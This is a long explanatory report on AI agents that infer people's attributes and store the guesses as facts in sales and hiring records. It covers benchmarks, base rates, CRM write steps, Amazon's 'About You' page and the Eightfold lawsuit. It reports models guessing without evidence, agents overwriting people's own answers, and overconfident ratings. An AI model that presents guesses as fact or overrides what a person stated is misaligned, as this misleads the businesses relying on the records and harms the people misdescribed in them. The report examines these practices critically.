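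A payroll officer and a head of payroll have roughly the same occupation, but only the head is likely to choose the software. SynthPAI's eight attributes don't include seniority, so the 97.5% doesn't cover what the company most needs to know. The scoring of occupation can also be lenient. Khan and colleagues, for instance, accept close synonyms and compatible role categories.

The study of IT decision-makers in the previous section is closer to the sales question. It tested brokers' methods rather than language models, but the brokers' poor results are a reason to be wary of a guess about who makes decisions. If a current staff page gives the person's title, the agent should copy it.

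### Gender, age and ethnicity

The evidence is strongest for gender, and the results vary a lot with the material. GPT-4 scored 97.8% on the Reddit profiles. Staab and colleagues also tested it on 1,900 Twitter users from a research competition, with 100 tweets each, and it scored 90.2%. The competition's best specialised program scored 82.2%, though on a different sample. A weaker model scored 75% when guessing from adverts.

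GPT-4 guessed Reddit users' ages to within five years 78.3% of the time. That is good enough to tell students from pensioners, but it will often put someone in the wrong ten-year band.

A sales lead usually comes with a name and an email address instead of 100 tweets. None of these tests gave the model only a name, so their scores don't measure how often guesses from a name alone are wrong. Errors will come from names that don't clearly indicate gender. A model can safely guess that Helen is a woman, but Andrea is usually a woman's name in Britain and a man's name in Italy, so the gender of an Andrea Rossi in Leeds is hard to guess. Many Chinese given names lose information about gender when written in the Latin alphabet, because different characters end up with the same spelling.

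Surnames are a worse guide to ethnicity, since people can get them through marriage, adoption or a single distant ancestor. Many surnames are also common in several ethnic groups. Suppose 70% of the people with some surname are white and 30% are Black. The best single guess for each of them is "white", which is right 70% of the time but wrong for every Black person with the name.

This research has much less evidence on ethnicity than on gender. The Reddit, SynthPAI and advert tests did not include ethnicity. The census experiment did include race, and GPT-4 did better than always guessing the most common answer, but race was not among the attributes on which it nearly matched the trained program. The IcebergExplorer results in the previous section combine ethnicity with name, sex and age, so they don't show a result for ethnicity alone.

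### Health and rare conditions

The health evidence comes from people who were already talking about their health. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess was right for 74.6% of mental-health attributes and 80.4% of demographic and economic ones. Its first guess about how often the person got social or emotional support was right only 39.6% of the time. These results can't be applied to a company that has only a few business emails from a lead, because it is in a far weaker position to guess.

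AutoProfiler also guesses at users' health from ordinary Reddit histories. Of the attributes it inferred, 56.2% fell into a sensitive group that includes health, family matters and personal experiences. Du and colleagues had no true answers to check against for these users, so the accuracy of the health guesses is unknown.

If a condition is rare, even an accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a company runs a model on 10,000 people, 2% of whom have the condition. The model catches 90% of those who have it and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't.

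| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flags, or about 16%, are right. The rest are attached to people who don't have the condition. These people outnumber those who do by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

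The model's overall accuracy doesn't show how often its flags are wrong. It classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 people correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, but a program that never flagged anybody would score 98%. A buyer should ask what share of the flags are correct in a population like its own.

Common attributes cause much less trouble. If half the people on the list were women and the model had the same error rates, 90% of its "female" labels would be right. The company would have to cut false alarms from 10% to 1% for even 65% of its rare-condition flags to be correct. The "recently on maternity leave" entry in Marsh's record is more like the rare condition than like gender, because few people on a sales list will have been on maternity leave recently.

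### Intention to buy

None of the benchmarks above includes intention to buy. The nearest work is on recent systems, mentioned in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), that predict a user's goals and next actions from their observed activity. Predicting that Marsh's employer will buy payroll software this quarter requires a much larger inference.

A guess about intention is also hard to test, because there is nothing to check it against when the model makes it. A company could wait and see who buys, but its salespeople will have called the leads marked "likely to buy" first, and some of those leads will have bought because of the call. For a fair test, the company would have to hide the scores from its salespeople until the quarter was over. A vendor that quotes an accuracy figure should be able to say whether its customers hid the scores.

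A score can still be useful when most of the labels are false. Suppose 2% of 10,000 leads will buy this quarter, and the model makes errors at the same rates as in the health example. By calling only the 1,160 flagged leads, the sales team would reach 180 of the 200 buyers with about an eighth of the calls. The score would work well for deciding whom to call first, but 980 people who won't buy would have "likely to buy" in their records.

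### Why test scores overstate accuracy in use

The first problem with the tests is that their texts were chosen or written to reveal personal attributes. Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 Reddit forums that they thought likely to reveal such attributes, and scored the model only where they could find an answer themselves. The invented users in SynthPAI were told to write comments that strongly reflected their profiles without stating the attributes outright. Real people mostly write about other things, and they may hardly write to a payroll vendor at all.

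SynthPAI also leaves out many of the cases where the cues are misleading. Yukhymenko and colleagues compared their human labels with the invented profiles, found that the two agreed 83% of the time, and kept only the labels that matched. This is reasonable for a clean test, but it removes the cases where a careful reader reached a plausible but false conclusion, which are the cases an enrichment customer should worry about.

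The finished benchmark has 1,110 scorable attributes out of 2,400 (eight for each of 300 people), so more than half have no score. An agent that had to fill in all eight fields for each person would have to answer all 2,400. GPT-4's 76% accuracy on the scorable attributes amounts to about 844 correct answers. If it also guessed a third of the unscored ones correctly (an invented figure), its accuracy across all the fields would be 53%.

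Nothing in the usual procedure discourages such guesses, and a model that answers at random when it has no evidence scores at least as well as one that leaves the field blank. The 2023 prompt requires three guesses for every attribute, and its options for income run from "No income" to "Very High", with no "cannot tell" option. The models rarely refused. Even Google's, which refused most often, did so for only 10.7% of the requests, often apparently because a comment mentioned something like domestic violence. *Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) still builds its prompt from the 2023 template.

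Near misses also count as correct. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) keeps the rule that an age within five years is correct, so a guess of 43 for a woman of 47 passes, although it puts her in the wrong band of Marsh's table. It also reports how often the right answer is among the model's top three guesses. In its example, "Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain" counts as correct for someone in Qatar. Khan and colleagues accept the right country where the true answer is a city. In a record, however, a job title or age band holds only one value, which often has to be exact.

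Agents may guess more accurately in practice than these tests suggest. Several tests leave out the easy cases in which people state their age or sex, which an agent would use. Most of the models tested are also old. GraphProfiler, for example, uses GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Newer models will do better where the data contains clues, but they won't fix the problems with scoring, and a company can only learn how accurate its agent is by checking a sample of its own records.

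### Confidence, and who gets the wrong answer

A model can attach a confidence level to each guess. This is useful only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that guesses it rates as 80% likely turn out right about 80% of the time. A company could then store the high-confidence guesses and leave the other fields blank.

Du and colleagues compared AutoProfiler's confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the accuracy of 1,000 guesses about Reddit users. Accuracy was 93% at a score of 3 and 100% at scores of 4 and 5. The system gave 98% of its guesses a 4 or 5, so filtering out lower scores would remove almost none of them, even though the scores appear very well calibrated. The lowest score had so few guesses that its true accuracy could be anywhere from 15% to 99.5%.

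The 100% is also suspicious because two of the researchers judged the guesses themselves, with no true answers to check against, so a false but plausible guess would have passed. On Twitter, where outside information was available for checking, AutoProfiler with GPT-4 got 86% to 90% of attributes right, depending on the group. If its confidence there was as high as on Reddit, many of the wrong answers must have had a confidence score of 4 or 5. This is one system and an older model, so the results don't settle how well current models are calibrated, but they are a poor basis for trusting a confidence score in a record.

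The lower-ranked guesses may be a better sign of doubt. In the mental-health conversations, the model's first guess was right 76.5% of the time, but the right answer was among its top three guesses 94.3% of the time. The right answer was therefore ranked second or third in about 18% of cases, and a record that keeps only the first guess omits it.

A method that relies on averages will do worst for people who differ from the average, such as male nurses and students who start at 35. There is some evidence of this in the advert study. The model's accuracy on employment was 62%, but it scored only about 35% on macro F1, a measure that gives every category equal weight, however few people are in it. The model did well on the most common employment situation and much worse on the others. Similarly, Staab and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to guess "low income" for people with no income.

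AutoProfiler was slightly more accurate about academics than about celebrities on Twitter, which Du and colleagues attribute to the academics' more formal and explicit writing. But the gap was only one to four points with GPT-4 and GPT-5, and another copy of GPT-4 checked the guesses about celebrities, while humans checked those about academics. The SynthPAI profiles don't include ethnicity, so they can't be used to test whether a model misjudges some ethnic groups more than others.

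The 2023 prompt offers only "male" and "female", so any guess about a non-binary person is wrong. Chen, Tag and colleagues left gender-diverse users out of their gender results because there were only six and the census figures had no matching category. An enrichment agent with the same two options would still fill in the gender field for these users.

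## How a guess becomes a recorded fact

The newsletter thanks a Helen Marsh for running a cake stall during her maternity leave. There is only about a 25% chance that she is the Helen Marsh in the payroll company's records. Suppose the agent's model is suitably cautious and concludes that "she may have been on maternity leave recently". The agent's software drops the "may" at the write step, when it saves the model's answer in a field, so her record contains "recently on maternity leave".

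The write step usually goes like this:

1. The software sends the model a question, some information about the person, and instructions on what form the answer should take.
2. The model returns an answer, sometimes with reasons, sources and a confidence level.
3. The software checks that the answer fits the field.
4. The software saves the answer in the field. It either saves the reasons, sources and confidence somewhere else or discards them.

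### A field holds one value

Fields hold single values because software has to sort, count and filter them. A company can't easily find every head of payroll if half the entries read like "probably runs payroll, going by an old staff page". HubSpot (2026) therefore requires developers to choose a type for every "property", its word for a field. For fields that its AI fills in, the choices are text, numbers, checkboxes and lists, according to HubSpot's *Automatically populate records using smart properties*. A number field accepts 40 but not "about 40", and a ticked checkbox looks the same whether the model's confidence was 55% or 99%.

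Marsh's age band and buying intention are chosen from lists, so neither can include a "may". Her "personal context" is a text field that could hold the whole cautious sentence, so the instructions to the model are more likely to be why the caution was lost there. The CRM maker Attio advises users, in *AI attributes*, to tell the model how to format its answer and to give an example, such as "San Francisco, California, United States". This is sensible advice for keeping a column consistent, but if the payroll company's example of a conversation opener is "runs marathons", the model will tend to produce another short, definite phrase.

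The field's name also matters, because HubSpot's software uses it, along with the field's type, to draft the prompt. A user who creates a checkbox called "Decision-maker" will presumably get a yes-or-no question, although for most leads the accurate answer is a probability. HubSpot's sales page for this agent, *Data Agent*, advertises fields that "automatically determine" whether a new lead is a great fit.

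### Blanks and forced answers

If Attio's AI finds no information or can't interpret the prompt, Attio leaves the cell empty and doesn't charge for the attempt. HubSpot's agent can also finish without a value, but HubSpot still charges for the run, which gives customers some reason to reword the prompt until the agent returns a value.

Lists are more of a problem. Attio's "Classify record" function chooses from a list of options, and users can decide whether the AI may add new ones. If the AI's answer matches none of the options and it can't add any, the field stays empty. Attio suggests adding a fallback such as "Other", but that doesn't mean "unknown". If the options for family situation are "no children", "young children", "older children" and "other", choosing "other" means that none of the first three is true. A company can add "unknown" itself, but it has to think of doing so.

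The function also can't empty a field that already has a value. Suppose it labels Marsh "young children" because of the maternity leave in her record, and a colleague later deletes that entry. Running the function again could replace the label but not remove it. Somebody would have to notice and clear the field by hand.

Developers can force an answer more directly by restricting what the model can write. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. To make it choose from a list, a program can block every continuation that isn't on the list and scale up the probabilities of the permitted answers so that they total 100%. The table shows, with invented numbers, how this affects a question about someone's age.

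| Answer | Chance if the model can say anything | Chance if it must name an age band |
|---|---|---|
| "Cannot tell" | 70% | blocked |
| 35–44 | 12% | 40% |
| 45–54 | 9% | 30% |
| 25–34 | 6% | 20% |
| Another band | 3% | 10% |

These are the chances that the model writes each answer, not that the answer is true. The model would usually have answered "cannot tell", but the program blocks that answer and saves an age band every time, most often "35–44". Nobody reading the saved field can see that the most likely answer was blocked.

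A required field can have a similar effect without any blocking. Some programs reject an incomplete answer and ask the model again. If the model declines 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, it will decline three times in a row about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A program that allows three attempts would therefore get a value for about 66% of the people, even though the model usually declined because it couldn't tell.

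Models will also guess without much pressure, as they did in the Reddit tests and in GraphProfiler. Those were research systems, and HubSpot's and Attio's instructions give no figures for how often their agents invent a value to fit a field. HubSpot's management screen counts fills, successful runs and errors, and would presumably count an invented job title as a successful run.

### What the software keeps beside the value

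Dropping the word "may" would do less harm if the record noted the uncertainty nearby, and some products do note part of it. The table compares the instructions for HubSpot and Attio with VipeCloud's *How to Use the AI Contact Research Agent*, which describes an agent in another CRM.

| | HubSpot | Attio (web research) | VipeCloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | On a "Sources" tab | Appear when the user hovers over the confidence dot | The agent adds a research note to the record |
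| Confidence | Not mentioned | Optional green, yellow or red dot | A level for each change |
| Previous value | In the field's history | Not mentioned | Beside the new value |
| Approval of individual values | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required for medium and low confidence |

VipeCloud's design is the most careful of the three. Its agent saves a change automatically only when it has high confidence, and lists the rest under a notice for someone to approve. A badge marks every field the agent has changed, and users can reverse one change or all of them. If the agent had 25% confidence in the maternity leave entry, it would presumably hold it for approval.

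But the protection depends on the model giving uncertain guesses low confidence ratings. A system as confident as AutoProfiler would send almost nothing to a human. Attio's instructions don't define how confident the agent must be for a result to get a green dot. Attio's *Web research agent* introduces the ratings by promising that users can "stay confident in every result", even though some results can get red dots.

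Seeing the evidence also takes effort. In HubSpot, the user has to hover over the row, click a button, open the details and select the Sources tab. A salesperson might do that before an important call, but not for each of 200 people on a list. A search for everyone "likely to buy this quarter" compares only the words in the field, not the reasons for them.

A link to the source can make a false entry more convincing. The salesperson who checks Marsh's maternity leave will find a real newsletter item about a Helen Marsh who took leave. He will spot the mistake only if he considers that Leeds may have more than one Helen Marsh.

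Some ways of saving an AI's answer to the record may lose this information entirely. Attio's AI fields don't run automatically, so a company that wants every new record filled in sets up a workflow, a chain of automatic steps that ends by saving the AI's answer in what Attio calls a "regular attribute". Attio describes the dots and sources only for its AI fields and doesn't say whether they appear with an answer saved this way.

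HubSpot lets developers put all the fields their software creates into one group, so that users can see where the fields came from. This works if only that program fills in a field, but it doesn't help with a "job title" field that contains some titles people typed in and others that an agent guessed.

HubSpot also doesn't let users apply its "Sensitive Data" setting or validation rules to AI-filled fields. This limits how a company can set up a field, but Marsh's maternity leave is in an ordinary text field for conversation openers. The instructions don't mention any check on what the agent writes there.

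### Overwriting and merging

An agent can also replace a person's own answer. Suppose Marsh downloads a guide from the payroll company's website and selects "none" on the form for her role in choosing software. The company later sets its agent to fill in the same field every month. The agent finds the old staff page that lists her as head of payroll, concludes that she is a decision-maker, and replaces her answer.

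HubSpot makes this kind of setup easy. Users can attach an AI prompt to a custom field that they already use in reports and other tools, and schedule it to run daily, weekly or monthly. They must pick a "fill option" before a run, but the instructions don't explain the options, so users can't tell from them whether a run will overwrite existing answers. HubSpot keeps a history of each field's values, so the company could still find Marsh's "none" if it had a reason to look.

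Duplicate records add another risk. Companies often have two records for the same person, for example because she used a different email address, and they merge them so that two salespeople don't call her on the same day. Lyzr's agent, for instance, merges duplicates before it writes new data to the CRM. The software then has to choose between conflicting values. Suppose it always keeps the newest one, and fills any blanks from the other record:

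| Field | Record from the website form (March) | Record the agent created (June) | Merged record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Helen Marsh | Helen Marsh | Helen Marsh |
| Email | her work address | (blank) | her work address |
| Role in choosing software | none | decision-maker | decision-maker |
| Personal context | (blank) | recently on maternity leave | recently on maternity leave |

The system kept the agent's value over Marsh's own answer because it was three months newer. But June is when the agent wrote the value, and the staff page it came from may be years older. Under a rule that keeps the newest value, an agent that keeps rewriting old information will therefore override a person who filled in a form once.

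The merged record also looks more reliable than the agent's record did, because it has a working email address that Marsh supplied. If the two records belonged to different women, the company would have trouble separating them unless the software had tracked which record each value came from.

### Copies

The payroll company's CRM probably sends its data to other software, such as an email program, an advertising platform and a call centre's system. Somebody sets up these connections field by field, so that "job title" in one program goes to "job title" in the next. The other programs will often have no field for the confidence dot or the list of sources, so the call centre receives "recently on maternity leave" without either.

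Copies can also form within one program. Attio has a function that writes a summary of a record from the values in its fields. For Marsh, it might produce "Helen Marsh is Head of Payroll, has recently been on maternity leave and is likely to buy this quarter." This sentence combines a job title from a staff page with two guesses. The function can't read notes or emails, so the summary would omit a colleague's note saying "not sure this is the right Helen Marsh."

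### Counting the same guess twice

An agent can also mistake a copy of a claim for independent evidence, a problem usually called circular reporting. Suppose the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 1. An agent then finds evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The agent saves the claim, and another program copies it.

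If the agent later finds the copy and treats it as a second source of the same quality, it will multiply by four again:

1 × 4 × 4 = 16, so odds of 16 to 1, or 94%

The copy adds no evidence to the first guess. It would contain the claim whether or not the claim was true, so the correct likelihood ratio is 1. The odds should have stayed at 4 to 1, and each further copy counted as evidence makes the error worse.

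| Times the agent counts the evidence | Odds it calculates | Probability it calculates | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 80% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 80% |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% | 80% |

Real sources are often only partly independent. Suppose the compilers of a second database copy from the first in half of cases and do their own research in the other half. Their research finds the claim in 80% of cases where it is true and 20% of cases where it is false. If the first database contains the claim, the second will also contain it 90% of the time when it is true (50% from copying and 40% from research) and 60% of the time when it is false (50% and 10%). The ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5, so the odds that the claim is true rise from 4:1 to 6:1, a probability of 86%. The agreement is some evidence for the claim, but much weaker evidence than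 the agent would assume.

Current products often let agents read their own guesses. Attio's web agent can see every field in the record during its research. HubSpot lets users choose another field in the same record as the source for a new one, and the Sources tab may then link back only to a record in the CRM. Lyzr's agents collect data from the web, social media and the customer's existing CRM at the same time. This access is useful because an agent that can't see a person's employer will have trouble finding the right person, but it also means the agent sees any errors from earlier runs.

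In Marsh's case, this could affect the identity matching. The agent first gave odds of 1 to 3 that the newsletter was about her, because it matched only her name and city. On the next run, her record includes a recent maternity leave, which the newsletter also mentions. A match on a detail true of one woman in 50 could multiply the odds by 40 (an invented but reasonable figure), raising them to about 13 to 1, or a 93% probability. The newsletter would then appear to be about the right woman because of a detail the agent took from the newsletter.

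People can also make a stored guess look confirmed by repeating it. Suppose a salesperson reads the record before a call and types "back from mat leave, try again in January" in his notes. HubSpot's agent can use call notes as a source, so it would find a note from a colleague that appears to confirm the leave. To avoid this, the agent would need to know where each value originally came from, but the write step tends to lose that information.

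### Amazon's "About You" page

In May 2026, Amazon gave its American customers a page called "About You" that shows some of what its software has concluded about them. The page opened around the time Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping, an AI assistant built into the store's search bar, according to the French technology site Clubic. It got little attention until October, when a customer named Megan Montgomery posted screenshots of her page on the social network Threads. Infobae's *Amazon tiene una página web que expone el perfil de los clientes* (2026) reports that the post had more than a million views within a day.

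Amazon says it personalises shopping with a customer's purchases, searches, reviews, saved lists and conversations with the assistant. Unlike those in Marsh's record, the page's conclusions therefore come from customers' own activity rather than scraped websites or brokers' files, so Amazon doesn't have to work out which Helen Marsh a web page is about. It can still confuse customers with the people they shop for. Mynavi News' *Amazon、購入履歴から「身体的特徴」まで推測* (2026) points out that a purchase may be a gift and a saved list may be research for somebody else.

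Montgomery's page described her as "probably" owning a Shark vacuum cleaner and, without a "probably", as having flat buttocks. She suspected that the software inferred this from a pair of leggings she had bought, which Cybernews' *Amazon feature goes viral after claiming user has a flat ass* describes as designed to make the buttocks look larger. She said the entry wasn't wrong. But people buy such leggings for other reasons, and one would expect a retailer to be surer that a customer owns a vacuum cleaner than of the shape of her body.

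Other customers then posted their own entries. The examples in FOX 5 DC's *What does Amazon actually think of you* include "Cannot keep real plants alive", "Cusses when scared" and "Husband has skinny legs". Amazon sorts the entries into categories such as "home and family" and "interests and hobbies", and Clubic reports that the swearing and another customer's reluctance to trust people both appeared under hobbies. Again, the problem seems to be a fixed list with no category for statements about someone's character.

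The flat statements may not all be guesses. One customer complained on Reddit that the page contained details from his reviews. If a woman writes in a review that some trousers suit her husband's skinny legs, then "Husband has skinny legs" is a fair record of what she said. Another entry on FOX 5 DC's list, "Does not want to be reminded about rip currents unless asking specifically", sounds very much like an instruction to the assistant. Perhaps Amazon uses "probably" for what it inferred, and the entries without it are things customers said.

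That would be a good system, but the evidence for it is mixed. If Montgomery is right about the leggings, Amazon inferred the entry about her body but didn't mark it with a "probably". Infobae also mentions a 40-year-old woman whose profile described her as a 50-year-old man, which she is unlikely to have told Amazon. A customer in a sellers' forum, under the heading *"About You" section (beta) in your Amazon Buyer account*, objects that the page lists brands she supposedly "prefers" or "favors" after a single purchase. Each brand links to the orders behind it, so Amazon keeps the source, but one order isn't enough to show that she "prefers" a brand.

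Some of the screenshots are poor evidence of what the software does. Clubic repeats a warning from the technology site XDA that some are probably AI-generated jokes. Customers can also write entries themselves, as the Israeli news site ynet notes in *לה יש ישבן שטוח, לו יש רגליים רזות*, so even a real screenshot may show something the customer typed. Engadget's *How to find your Amazon 'About You' page* describes a "Create" button for this purpose and an option to paste in information about the customer from another AI assistant. A guess by a different company's model could then appear on the page as information from the customer.

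Journalists who checked their own pages mostly found milder entries. ynet's reporters saw only hedged ones, which described them as "probably" preferring Greek yoghurt and "probably" liking ready-made salad kits. They wondered whether Amazon had toned the page down after the fuss, but had no evidence of this. According to Infobae, a TechCrunch journalist's page correctly stated that she practised photography and played collectible card games.

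The errors in these checks often concerned families. Clubic reports that the page gave the wrong first name for a Business Insider writer's spouse, but correctly said that she was gradually replacing her kitchen equipment. In WCPO's *What does Amazon think it knows about you*, the economist Janet Harrah says that Amazon seems to think she has small children at home, though her youngest is 22.

A presenter on the American radio network NPR found 44 entries on his page, including one about a 13-year-old child. He said in NPR's *How personal data is being used to control what customers see* (2026) that his child was 12 and would turn 13 the following month. A stored age becomes wrong over time unless the software also keeps a date of birth or the date of the guess, so this entry would be correct only for the year after the child's birthday.

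Amazon presents the page as a way for customers to control their recommendations. They can correct an entry, comment on it, or remove it so that Amazon no longer uses it for personalisation. Marsh has none of these options with the payroll company. But Amazon also says that customers "share" details through their shopping history, and that these "come directly from your choices". Montgomery chose to buy leggings, but Amazon or its software produced the description of her body. Calling that description something she shared blurs the difference between what a company observes and what it infers.

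In Europe, Amazon (2026) had to separate data that consumers provided from data that it observed or inferred, for a report on profiling that it submits to the European Commission. According to Clubic, Amazon said in the report that the only thing it infers to personalise its European stores is which kinds of product a customer has never looked at but might like to discover. This is consistent with the American page, because Alexa for Shopping is available only to customers in the United States.

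The other people described on the page have no such control. Montgomery could open her account and delete the entry about her body. But the husband with the supposedly skinny legs is described in his wife's account, and the man called a "bad father" in another screenshot WCPO mentions is described in his child's. The men can't correct these entries without the logins, and they may never find out the entries exist.

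## What stored guesses are used for

The harm a false entry does to the person it describes depends on who acts on it. If Helen Marsh is wrongly recorded as having just returned from maternity leave, a salesperson who believes the entry may send her an awkward email, while a recruiter may decide not to call her.

### Sales messages and lead scores

The payroll company would probably use the entry to open an email to Marsh. An email program would take "recently on maternity leave" from her record and write a friendly first line such as "I hope you're settling back in after the baby." If the leave was another woman's, Marsh would find this odd and delete the message. If she had recently lost a pregnancy, the line would be painful to read, but a wrong guess in most fields would only annoy her for a few seconds. Companies do use guesses this way, since vendors such as lemlist sell agents for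 the purpose.

Salespeople use a lead score to decide whom to call first. Suppose the company gives 40 points to a decision-maker, 30 to someone likely to buy this quarter, 20 for an employer with more than 200 staff and 10 for opening an email (the numbers are invented). Its salespeople call everyone with at least 60. If Marsh chooses the software for an employer of that size and has opened an email, she should get 70 points and a call. If the agent has labelled her an "evaluator" instead, she gets 30 points and no call.

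Marsh loses a demonstration and perhaps a discount, and the company loses a possible sale. The mistake will also tend to last, because nobody calls her when the score is too low, so nobody finds out that it is wrong. A score that was too high would be corrected on the first call, when Marsh said that she had nothing to do with software.

### Prices, offers and health lists

The "likely to buy this quarter" entry could cost Marsh's employer money. Economists call it *personalised pricing* when a seller sets a price according to how much a particular customer seems willing to pay. A seller can do this without changing its list price. It can offer a discount to people it expects to walk away and withhold it from those it expects to buy anyway, as Patrick Dodd and Hanoku Bathula of the University of Auckland point out in an article published by Inside Retail.

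Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs the seller $60, and the seller is considering a $15 discount. With these invented chances of a sale, it should send the discount only to the undecided customers:

| Label in the record | Chance of a sale at $100 | Chance of a sale at $85 | Expected profit without discount | Expected profit with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to buy | 80% | 90% | $32.00 | $22.50 |
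| Undecided | 30% | 60% | $12.00 | $15.00 |

When the software wrongly labels an undecided customer "likely to buy", she doesn't get the discount and can't see that other people received a better offer. If she buys, she pays $15 more than she would have with the right label. The seller loses only $3 on average from the same mistake, so the seller has less reason than she does to fix the label.

There is stronger evidence that companies personalise offers than that they use stored guesses to do it. Lindsay Owens, who runs the American think tank Groundwork Collaborative, told NPR that Expedia had charged more for a New York hotel room when customers logged on from a wealthier area, and that Target had raised prices in its app as shoppers approached the store. Walmart has patented a way to change the price of mayonnaise once a shopper has tuna in the cart, but says it has no plans to use it.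 These examples rely on a shopper's location or the contents of her cart, and don't require a stored guess about her family or income.

In another example, Amazon's "About You" page correctly guessed that Owens has a three-year-old. She worries that a shop could charge her more for children's painkillers because it knows she probably has a sick child at home. After the interview, Amazon told NPR that it offers all customers "the same everyday low prices" and doesn't use personal information to charge anyone more. Owens admits that it is hard to know how widespread personalised pricing is because companies keep their methods quiet.

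Dodd and Bathula are similarly cautious. They cite an FTC investigation, which found that firms helping retailers set prices had access to customers' location, demographics, browsing history and mouse movements. The systems using this information could influence prices and discounts, but this does not show that they did so for a given customer. The FTC is now consulting on an enforcement policy. In New Zealand, a consumer group has warned about supermarket loyalty data, but there is no evidence that supermarkets there use it to set individual prices.

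Employers can use the same method on wages, to estimate the least that somebody will accept. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, has documented that it personalises some of the bonus challenges it offers drivers. Dodd and Bathula also cite research on 1.5 million Uber trips in the UK that associated changing fares with lower hourly earnings. They note that this doesn't prove Uber calculates each driver's minimum. Some people gain from personalised offers, including customers who can afford a product only with the discount.

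Health guesses often reach a buyer as a list, where a person's inclusion is itself the guess. In 2026, California's privacy agency took action against a broker that sold lists of people by health condition, more than a decade after the FTC described this trade. An advertiser that buys a diabetes list sends everyone the same leaflet, so it doesn't look at individual records. A leaflet about blood-sugar monitors does little harm to someone without diabetes, unless her family or employer sees it and concludes that she has the disease. But a list of people who supposedly have dementia would be as useful to a telephone fraudster as to a care home.

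### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler has a degree in computer science and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. She applied for thousands of jobs over four years without getting an interview, according to *Нейросети вносят людей в «черные списки»* (2026), a report by the Russian news site CNews based on a Guardian article. Many of the employers used software from Eightfold AI, a Californian company whose customers include Microsoft, PayPal and Starbucks.

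On January 20, 2026, Kistler and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California state court on behalf of everyone in their position. The case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, is now in federal court. Their lawyers' *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Sagafi, Aaronson and colleagues, 2026) alleges that Eightfold secretly compiles reports on applicants and sells them to employers. The company disputes this, and no court has made any findings.

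According to the complaint, Eightfold's reports combine the application with material about the applicant's career from public sources such as blogs and conference pages, data on comparable employees elsewhere, and predictions about her personality and future. The plaintiffs also believe that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity. They quote its privacy policy, which lists "inferences" used to build a profile of a person's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes, among other things. The law firm Akin Gump, in *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), gives "team player" and "introvert" as examples of the alleged labels.

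Eightfold then gives the applicant a "Match Score" for the job. The complaint describes the calculation with the help of a post by one of the company's engineers:

1. A language model compares the applicant's profile with the job description, looking for similar work even where the job titles differ.
2. The software calculates more specific features. These include how far her skills overlap with the job's requirements, which titles she is likely to hold in future, how likely she is to join a company of this kind, and how much she resembles people who have done the job well.
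3. It combines the features into a score from 0 to 5, in steps of half a point, using tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs whose outcomes are known.

Employers see the applicants ranked by score. The plaintiffs allege that employers often discard the lowest-ranked applicants before a person has looked at their applications.

Some of the inputs, such as an applicant's future job title and her willingness to join the company, are guesses of the kind an enrichment agent writes into a sales record. The score is another inference. Eightfold calls the score a "likelihood of success", but the outcomes it advertises as training data include who got interviews, offers and jobs. A model trained on these outcomes is partly predicting whom employers would have chosen rather than who would do the work well.

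In December 2025, Kistler applied to PayPal for two senior product-manager jobs through web addresses containing "eightfold.ai/careers" and got no interview for either. Her legal complaint describes what Eightfold did with her data "upon information and belief", a phrase for claims that a party believes but cannot yet prove. It does not give her score or identify a false entry that kept her from getting a job, and she objects that she was never able to check.

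### Why the plaintiffs call the score a consumer report

Job applicants who suspect an algorithm usually sue for discrimination. Older, disabled and Black applicants, for example, are suing Workday, another supplier of hiring software, alleging that its tools discriminate. A federal judge has refused to dismiss that case, as Hill (2026) reports in *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*. Kistler and Bhaumik don't have to prove bias because they rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US law that regulates secret files on people whether or not the files are fair.

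Despite its name, the Act covers more than credit. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced it, complained about a company with files on 45 million people that recorded their drinking and adultery, often from talking to the neighbours. The Act therefore defines a *consumer report* broadly. The definition has three main parts:

- A consumer reporting agency communicates the information. An agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, for a fee, in order to supply such reports to others.
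- The information bears on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life.
- Somebody uses it, expects to use it or collected it to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things.

The plaintiffs argue that the Match Score fits all three. Eightfold evaluates information about applicants, the result concerns their personal characteristics, and employers pay for it in order to choose whom to hire. If the court agrees, both Eightfold and its customers would have duties that the plaintiffs say they have ignored:

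| Stage | Who must act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Before the employer gets a report | Employer | Tell the applicant in a separate document and get her written permission |
| Before the agency supplies it | Agency | Obtain the employer's certification that it follows these rules and won't use the report to discriminate unlawfully |
| Before a rejection based on the report | Employer | Give the applicant a copy, explain her rights and let her respond |
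| Throughout | Agency | Follow reasonable procedures to make reports as accurate as possible, show people their files and sources on request, and investigate disputes |

The third duty would change hiring the most. An employer that used a score to reject 5,000 people would first have to contact each of them and show them what it had relied on. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*, a guide for employers, notes that companies already do this for background checks, which usually come after a job offer. Automatic screening eliminates far more people, and most of them receive neither a copy of the data nor a way to correct it.

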